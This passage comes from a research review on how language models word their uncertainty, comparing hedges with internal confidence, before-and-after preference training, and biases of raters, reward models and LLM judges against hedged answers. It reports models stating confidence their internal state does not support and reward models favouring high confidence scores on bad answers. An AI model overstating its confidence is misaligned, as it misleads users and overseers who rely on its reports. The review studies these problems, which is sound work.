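Qwen3-32B is more confident internally when it writes "possibly" on SciQ, a set of school science questions, than when it writes "probably" on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure films. A reader would need to know how hard the task is for the model to interpret either word. In a survey that Liu and Cohan cite, people's median reading of "probably" was 70%. This is close to the model's internal confidence when it uses the word on PopQA, but 26 points below its confidence when it uses the word on SciQ.

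The marker rankings for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are stable largely because of the contrast between hedged and plain statements. Excluding plain statements lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. As with the rankings by accuracy, some of this drop may come only from near-synonyms swapping places. "Probably" had a higher value than "possibly" on all 11 datasets. In Qwen3-32B's answers, some hedges therefore seem to reliably express more doubt than others, but none seems to stand for a fixed level of confidence.

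The seventh measure compares the markers' values with the faithfulness score across datasets. The correlation was negative for all three models (−0.21, −0.49 and −0.11), so their markers tended to go with higher internal confidence on datasets where their wording was less faithful. The instruction to hedge may explain this, because a model told to hedge will do so even on easy questions where its internal confidence is high. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "likely" that the gas in fizzy drinks is carbon dioxide, with an internal confidence of 1.00. Such needless hedges also make the markers' values more similar, so the markers might distinguish levels of confidence more clearly in models that aren't told to hedge.

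Liu and Cohan also tested four models with the kind of prompt that *MetaFaith* recommends. The prompt made the markers harder to tell apart, reducing the spread within a dataset from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't clear why a prompt that makes wording more faithful by human standards would have this effect.

The tests covered short answers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Larger models' markers were more stable but not more clearly separated by internal confidence. None of the 13 models is among the current leaders, so the exact figures are less informative than the pattern.

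### Assertive explanations

The tone of a longer answer can convey confidence even without an explicit marker. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and report its uncertainty. To measure tone, they trained GPT-4o on texts that human coders had rated for assertiveness. The rank correlation between GPT-4's certainty and the assertiveness of its explanations was only 0.3.

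What the researchers call the model's "internal" certainty is a confidence score that GPT-4 stated, adjusted using its accuracy on other statements. They didn't estimate it by resampling. The low correlation therefore shows a mismatch between two things the model wrote, and either could differ from its internal confidence.

They also asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of such explanations. These ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the trained model's ratings, but only 0.15 with GPT-4's certainty. The second figure was probably lowered by the inclusion of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive, which changed the tone but not GPT-4's certainty about the verdict. For the original explanations alone, the correlation with GPT-4's certainty was 0.19, still weak.

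Correlations like these measure ranking, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They don't show whether the explanations were too assertive on average, and a rating of 8 out of 10 for assertiveness doesn't mean that a reader infers an 80% chance of the answer being right.

### Hedging as a direction in the activations

Researchers can also look inside the model for what controls its wording. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, collected the activations of three small models at the end of each question. They averaged them over the questions that drew the most doubtful answers, did the same for the most confident ones, and subtracted:

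$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{doubtful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{confident}}$$

The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction *r* in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of *r* to the activations, a technique called steering, made the models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, so it seems to control the expression of doubt in general. But the measure of doubt included refusals such as "I don't know", and hedged answers that weren't refusals were rare before steering. The direction may therefore have as much to do with declining to answer as with hedging.

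Expressed doubt correlated only moderately with how much the models' sampled answers differed in meaning, averaging about 0.3 for the three small models and 0.60 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the mismatch is harmless. If a model refuses a question every time, its answers express great doubt but all agree, so resampling makes the model look certain.

Ji and colleagues then corrected the wording by steering the model's activations towards doubt when they detected a likely hallucination. The more the disagreement between samples exceeded the doubt in the wording, the more strongly they steered. Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average. For Mistral 7B, they fell from 46.9% of responses to 29.1%, while refusals rose from 7.8% to 21.2%. Only about a third of that drop came from wrong answers that were now hedged, and most of the rest came from refusals. The share of right answers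 fell by about two percentage points.

### Missing information or missing words

When a model gives a wrong answer without hedging, it may have no internal sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that doesn't affect its wording. If the sign exists, better prompts, steering or training could make the wording reflect it. Otherwise, the warning has to come from outside the model.

There is good evidence that models' answers often leave out uncertainty that other measures detect. As the previous section described, GPT-5's confidence scores ranked its answers much better than its hedges did. But confidence scores can fail too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, although their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially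 better.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model can estimate its confidence before anyone asks for it. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a question and its own short answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The activations at the line break right after the answer already contained the estimate. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which the model had been less confident, its rating went down, though the question and answer stayed the same. These activations explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while token probabilities explained only 10%, so the ratings reflect more than how probable the answer's words were.

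Internal confidence can also affect what a model does, even if the model's wording doesn't reflect it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), four models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions tended to decline those on which they had earlier been less confident. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards higher confidence made it decline less often.

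Part of the error in confidence scores seems to arise when the model turns an estimate into a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated scores in two small models to a few components in the middle and later layers. Steering these components cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11. But lowering the score for every answer could produce much of this gain without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. It is also unclear whether the same components affect hedges, since Zhao and colleagues, like both of Kumaran's teams, studied ratings that the model gave on request.

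A model's activations seem to contain less information about self-consistent errors than about other errors. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from a model's activations, without resampling. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. The activations still contain a useful signal for self-consistent errors, but better wording could convey no more than that signal. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answers raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

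## Models compared before and after preference training

The tests so far show that models often sound surer than they should, but not why. Preference training is a plausible cause, because raters who favour unhedged answers would teach a model to drop its hedges. To check this, researchers compare a base model with the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again after preference training.

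### Markers in GPT-3 and LLaMA-2

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and confidence phrases at different training stages in two model families, using the same prompts as in their main test. In the GPT-3 family, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, used more hedges than confidence phrases, while text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, used more confidence phrases. The LLaMA-2 base models also used more hedges, while the versions with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF used more confidence phrases.

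The result for text-davinci-002 is the most useful because that model had learned to follow instructions and still favoured hedges, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the reversal. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. The GPT-3 versions are also an imperfect match, since OpenAI released davinci in 2020 and the other two in 2022, and they may differ in more than the last stage of training.

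Claude Instant and LLaMA-2 7B, which favoured hedges in the main test, are exceptions to the pattern.

The comparison also counts phrases without reporting how often the answers were right at each stage. If training made a model more accurate, it should hedge less, so the counts show that the models' tone changed but not whether their calibration improved or worsened.

### Confidence scores in Llama-3 and Tulu-2

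Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence scores instead of markers. They asked four open models multiple-choice questions about common sense and had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The models were versions of Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) and versions of Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. The scores were fairly spread out after supervised fine-tuning alone but bunched at the top of the scale after preference training.

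High scores are only a fault if the answers don't deserve them. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO themselves on the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) before and after. These are the results when the model answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 12% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
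| School science (SciQ) | 87% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72% | 76% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41% | 47% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Counting objects | 48% | 49% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Professional exams (MMLU) | 48% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.41 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, calibration was mostly better after ordinary PPO than after supervised fine-tuning, although they write that PPO made it worse. Across 12 comparisons, which include a second set of runs with step-by-step reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine, and accuracy rose in all nine. The largest gain was on arithmetic with reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

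When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so average confidence is the sum of ECE and accuracy. The next table uses this to estimate average confidence from the averages over all 12 comparisons. The last row shows a variant in which Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts.

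| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Estimated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 93.6% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 94.7% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PPO with requests for scores | 58.8% | 99.2% | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Most of the overconfidence was there before PPO. The fine-tuned model was about 94% confident while getting 55% of answers right. Ordinary PPO raised its confidence by about one percentage point and its accuracy by four, so ECE went down.

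The last row is better evidence against preference training. In ordinary PPO, the prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had little influence on them. When the training answers included these scores, the model's confidence rose to nearly 100% and its AUROC fell almost to chance, probably because reward models give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, even when the answers are poor.

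Effects on Mistral-7B were smaller and more mixed. With direct answers, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.017. The DPO-trained version had a higher ECE than the fine-tuned version in six of twelve comparisons and a lower ECE in the rest.

### Token probabilities

Older evidence concerns token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in option B. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran what they call a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF and found that its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. They weren't surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

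They could largely repair the damage by adjusting the temperature *T*, which flattens the probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of *T* = 2.5 for every task. On two-option questions, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 but leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it can correct only the overall level of confidence. Since the adjustment worked so well, RLHF had probably inflated the model's confidence without destroying much information about which answers were right. They warn that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't fix.

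Plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) show that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, and that the match was clearly worse after post-training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened Llama 2 70B's probabilities too. They matched its accuracy less closely and were less reliably higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

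Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation based on the training objective. Base training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise a loss called cross-entropy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it the model's favourite is right 70% of the time. If the model gives its favourite with probability *p*, its average loss is

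$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. Any other value costs the model something, so training tends to remove the miscalibration. Now suppose the model instead earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is largest at *p* = 1. The usual penalty for departing from the original model restrains this, but not by much. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of the penalty, the optimum raises *p* from 0.70 to 0.99. Nobody in this example dislikes hedges. Rewarding right answers is enough to make the model's probabilities overconfident.

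The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues mostly fit this account. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while the post-trained models were often overconfident. The closest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B, where the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO.

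*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) separates the effect of the training objective from that of the raters more cleanly. It describes training Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A taste for confident prose can't explain the result, because the DPO pairs didn't come from raters. The preferred answer was the training label, and the rejected one was a wrong label chosen at random or, for arithmetic and trivia, an empty string.

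However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning visibly led to overconfidence on MMLU exam questions in several open models. This is compatible with the Qwen3-4B finding, because minimising cross-entropy encourages calibration only on questions like those in the training data. The Qwen3-4B experiment trained and tested the model on the same kinds of task, whereas a general collection of instructions may differ greatly from MMLU.

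### The stages of Tülu 3

The intermediate versions of Ai2's Tülu 3 models are public, which allows a finer comparison. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four stages of the 8-billion-parameter model on 22,267 trivia questions. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check answers, not from raters. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as highly confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

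| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. Much of that increase reflects a fourfold rise in confident answers of all kinds. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled, from 4% to 13%, so calibration did worsen, but by less than the 14-fold figure suggests. DPO accounts for less than half of that rise in the error rate. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of confident answers by about four percentage points, DPO by three or four, and the last stage by two.

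These sizes are approximate. Three tables in *The Alignment Paradox* give 63, 97 and 186 confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model on the same number of questions, and two of the tables conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy because it matches the other studies of probabilities.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make confidence less useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares training methods for models that reason step by step. After reinforcement learning, confidence was the best guide to which completed chains of reasoning to trust, while after supervised fine-tuning it was more useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early.

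### Why probabilities and wording are separate

None of this evidence on probabilities shows how training affected hedges, because a model's wording can change separately from the probabilities of its answers. Suppose a model answers "I think it's Nouakchott" 60% of the time and names some other city, also with "I think", the other 40%. Training could raise Nouakchott's share to 99% and leave "I think" in place. It could also leave the shares unchanged and remove "I think" from every answer.

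Overconfident probabilities and a loss of hedges can also have different causes and remedies. Maximising reward concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers even if raters care only about correctness, while a model loses hedges only if something in its training favours unhedged text. Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature setting can correct the confidence calculated from them, but it doesn't add hedges to the answers.

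If both changes happen together, a test of faithful calibration can miss the harm. Suppose readers take "It's Nouakchott" to mean 90% confidence. When the model gives that answer in 60% of samples, the wording overstates its internal confidence by 30 points. If training raises the share to 99%, the wording understates it by only nine points, so the faithfulness score improves even though the answer is no more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues found similar stability in the post-trained Mistral-7B, where about 68% of confident errors persisted when they sampled the answers again.

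### Stated confidence after RLHF

Tian and colleagues provide the main evidence that the confidence a model expresses in words can still track accuracy after preference training has made its probabilities less reliable. They measured the confidence of preference-trained models by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed, by asking the model for a probability, or by asking it to choose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They used a survey of 123 people to convert the phrases to probabilities. The table gives the ECE of each method when the model offered a single guess.

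| Model | Questions | Sampled answers | Stated probability | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | TriviaQA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | SciQ | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
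| Llama 2 70B Chat | SciQ | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, both kinds of stated confidence were better calibrated than the sampled answers. Asking for several guesses first often improved calibration further. With four guesses, the ECE of ChatGPT's stated probabilities on SciQ fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Results for Claude 1 and Llama 2 were less consistent. With a single guess, every model was badly overconfident on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

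A model whose probabilities are overconfident can still choose fairly sensible phrases when asked, so bad probabilities aren't enough to infer bad wording. But Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only after RLHF. They can't rule out that it was better before, or that training reduced hedging in ordinary answers, where the model isn't given a list of phrases to choose from.

### Other explanations for the differences

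Comparing models before and after preference training does not isolate the raters' influence, because the models may also treat the prompt differently. A base model only continues text, so it may not treat "incorporate a hedge or a strengthener" as an instruction. It may instead follow a prompt that mentions uncertainty with uncertain language, which could explain some of the hedges in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 base models.

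Huang and colleagues tested the effect of format on confident errors. They gave post-trained models the questions in the usual chat format and again as bare text to complete:

| Model | Base, with examples | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper attributes most of the increase in confident errors to changes inside the model. Its counts support this only weakly for Mistral-7B and not at all for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where removing the chat format eliminated 85% and 66% of the increase. The prompts also weren't fully matched, because the base models saw two worked examples that the prompt without the chat format lacked. Still, even without the chat format, all three post-trained models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base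 versions, so the format can't easily explain the whole increase.

Chat models may also be harder to measure with a single prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

Answer length also changes between stages. In a second model family that Huang and colleagues tested, based on Mistral-7B, highly confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" often have middling probabilities, which lower the average. With the threshold at 80% instead of 95%, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341). The apparent fiftyfold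 increase after DPO is therefore a poor measure of how much more confident the model became in its facts.

None of these comparisons isolates the raters' effect, which would require training two models on the same questions with the same objective and changing only how the preferred answers treat hedges. The comparisons do give good evidence that post-training inflates a model's probabilities, and the experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that a preference objective can do so without raters. For hedges and confidence phrases, the evidence that preference training is responsible comes mainly from two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

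Those two models are long out of date. The newer comparisons run their stage-by-stage tests on released models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters, and they measure probabilities or confidence scores instead of markers. The leading models are much larger, and their developers may train them quite differently. The fall in OpenAI's hallucination rate between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer training doesn't always make a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't.

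## What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training teaches a model to drop its hedges only if the training signal favours answers without them. Researchers have tested raters and reward models separately, so their results can show where a bias against hedges enters and how large it is.

### How tone affects raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone changes how people judge an answer. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and give how-to advice. In one version, they told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another, to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

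Separate groups of raters judged the 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors such as false statements, and a third rated assertiveness from 1 to 5. Using separate groups meant that a rater who liked an answer couldn't also rate it as more assertive. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers themselves also labelled a subset of 300 examples for each type of error.

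Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. The cautious instruction also made some answers worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault. Adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer would probably lower its rating much less than the correlation suggests.

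The results on errors are better evidence of a bias, because the researchers excluded refusals and could compare the raters' judgements with their own labels. Raters missed some false statements in answers of every tone, but they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more false statements than answers written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers' labels showed fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The labels aren't fully independent, since the people who made them knew what the study was testing.

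Hedges and confidence phrases seem to affect raters much less when they can check the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave nine people answers to trivia questions together with the correct answer. Each person judged 100 answers that were plain, hedged or marked with a confidence phrase. Their judgements were 87.3% accurate for both plain answers and those with confidence phrases, and 87.0% accurate for hedged answers. But these people judged correctness rather than choosing the answer they preferred, and a rater comparing two chatbot answers may have no reference to check them against.

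Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that preference training passes the bias on to models. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. They call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. The comparison does show that an answer can be rated highly without sounding especially assertive.

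### Markers in chosen and rejected answers

Experiments on tone don't show how often raters reject hedged answers in the data developers use for training. Zhou and colleagues counted markers in four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and summaries and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts.

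| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with the marker was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Confidence phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Hedges and confidence phrases were both more common in the texts raters rejected. If raters liked expressions of certainty, confidence phrases should have been more common in the chosen texts. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with confidence phrases and 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than those with confidence phrases, so they seem to slightly dislike markers in general.

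A model trained on these choices would learn to drop "I think" but not to add "I'm certain". It would still sound more certain, because readers take plain statements as confident.

The counts don't show why raters rejected the hedged texts. Zhou and colleagues didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and a hedged text may also be vaguer or less accurate than the text raters preferred. Some of the phrases they counted as hedges can also open a refusal, and raters may have disliked the refusal more than the doubt. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices. The counts are good evidence that the data slightly favour text without hedges, but weaker evidence that people dislike hedges themselves.

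### One reward model's scores for markers

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses that contained only the opening words, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confidence phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

The reward scores put the versions in the same order as the raters' choices, but with much larger gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points means a rater would choose the plain version over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters preferred plain text by only a few percentage points.

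The artificial responses may explain part of this, because a response that stops before naming a city is unlike anything in the training data and leaves the reward model only the marker to score. The researchers also used only capital-city questions, 30 phrases and one small, now old reward model. When a later study gave the same reward model complete answers, the model scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version in roughly 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the questions and on whether it had ranked the answers correctly without the hedge. This is still a clear preference, but much less than 99.7%.

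### Confidence scores attached at random

Leng and colleagues tested confidence scores instead of markers. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about quality. There were four conditions:

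| Condition | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Better response, no score | Worse response, no score |
| Reversed | Better response, low score | Worse response, high score |
| Better response twice | Better response, high score | Same response, low score |
| Worse response twice | Worse response, high score | Same response, low score |

The two main models were ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3, and a version of Tulu 2 trained with DPO. A DPO model can serve as its own reward model because the amount by which training raised an answer's probability can be used as its score.

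Without confidence scores, both models usually ranked the better response higher. In the reversed condition, they ranked the worse response higher much more often. When the two responses were identical, they favoured the one with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

The last condition is the most informative because these reward models favoured high confidence even on bad responses. Favouring it on good responses is reasonable, but a model that could distinguish bad responses from good ones should favour low confidence on the bad ones. The result fits the rise in confidence in Leng and colleagues' own training runs that asked for confidence scores.

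The strength of the bias depends on the prompt, though. In the main test, the researchers instructed the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. When they removed that instruction, the bias remained but was weaker. Few ordinary prompts ask for a confidence score, so the stronger result applies to an unusual situation. A number on a separate line is also a cruder signal than "I think" inside a sentence, and a reward model could treat the two differently.

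### Hedged answers in newer reward models

The best measurements for hedges come from *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026). They tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The oldest was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had studied. They gave the models each answer in a direct version, "The answer is…", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

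Fein and colleagues first set out how a good reward model should rank the versions. Let *C* be a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one and *U* the added uncertainty:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A right answer should always score higher than a wrong one, and a hedge should lower the score of a right answer but raise the score of a wrong one. The middle columns below show how often each reward model scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong answer. The final column shows how much less often it scored the right answer above the wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

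| Reward model | Arithmetic | MMLU exams | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27% | 38% | 31% | 39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3% | 6% | 24% | 17% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6% | 28% | 63% | 9% | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% | 27.1 |

All five reward models generally scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, except the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On arithmetic, the leading Skywork model scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

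The newer reward models had larger penalties than the OpenAssistant model, but that model was already poor at recognising right answers, so it had less accuracy to lose. The larger penalties therefore don't mean that reward models are getting worse overall, though improving them evidently doesn't remove the bias by itself.

The penalty for hedging would be less worrying if it depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. To test this, Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a reward model had ranked the direct answers correctly from those on which it hadn't. On MMLU, the leading Skywork model scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second. The AllenAI model did better on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. It usually scored the hedged version of the right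 answer higher when it had ranked the direct answers incorrectly, which shows that a reward model's response to hedges can reflect its own uncertainty.

The results were also mixed when the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers. For each reward model, they correlated the confidence level it scored highest with whether it had picked the right answer from the options. The correlation ranged from almost zero for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the leading Skywork model. Some reward models therefore contain useful information about when confidence is justified, though their scores for hedges mostly don't reflect it. Removing a single direction from the reward models' activations greatly reduced the penalty on hedges, which suggests that much of the penalty comes from a simple response to the wording.

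The main weakness of these tests is that they used one hedging sentence and short answers with little other content. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is a strong hedge, and a brief "probably" in a long explanation might lower an answer's score much less.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as raters, either to choose between answers for training or to compare finished models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges by inserting common markers from Zhou and colleagues' lists into answers without changing the facts. In one task, the judge saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to say whether the response was right. These are the shares of GPT-4's correct responses that each judge accepted:

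| Judge | Plain | Confidence phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most of the language model judges preferred plain answers to those with confidence phrases, and ranked answers with hedges last. The OpenAssistant reward model's scores followed the same order. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception in this task. The human judges who had the correct answers showed almost no bias of this kind, so a language model may be a poor substitute for a human judge when answers contain hedges.

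Some of the lost points may be defensible. One hedge inserted before an answer was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge that has to mark a response right or wrong could reasonably treat this as a failure to commit, especially if the instructions don't explain how to score it. The task also explains some of the differences. When GPT-4o instead had to choose between a right and a wrong response, hedging the right one lowered its accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%.

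A judge's bias against hedges can change which model appears better. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A developer who chose models this way would have a reason to avoid hedges even without preference training.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models on longer, open-ended responses. They rewrote pairs that people had ranked, making the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. The share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained for judging. General-purpose models with strong reasoning were among the least affected, at about 6% to 12%. Some of these changes are probably noise,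 since across all the biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from wrong to right nearly as often as from right to wrong.

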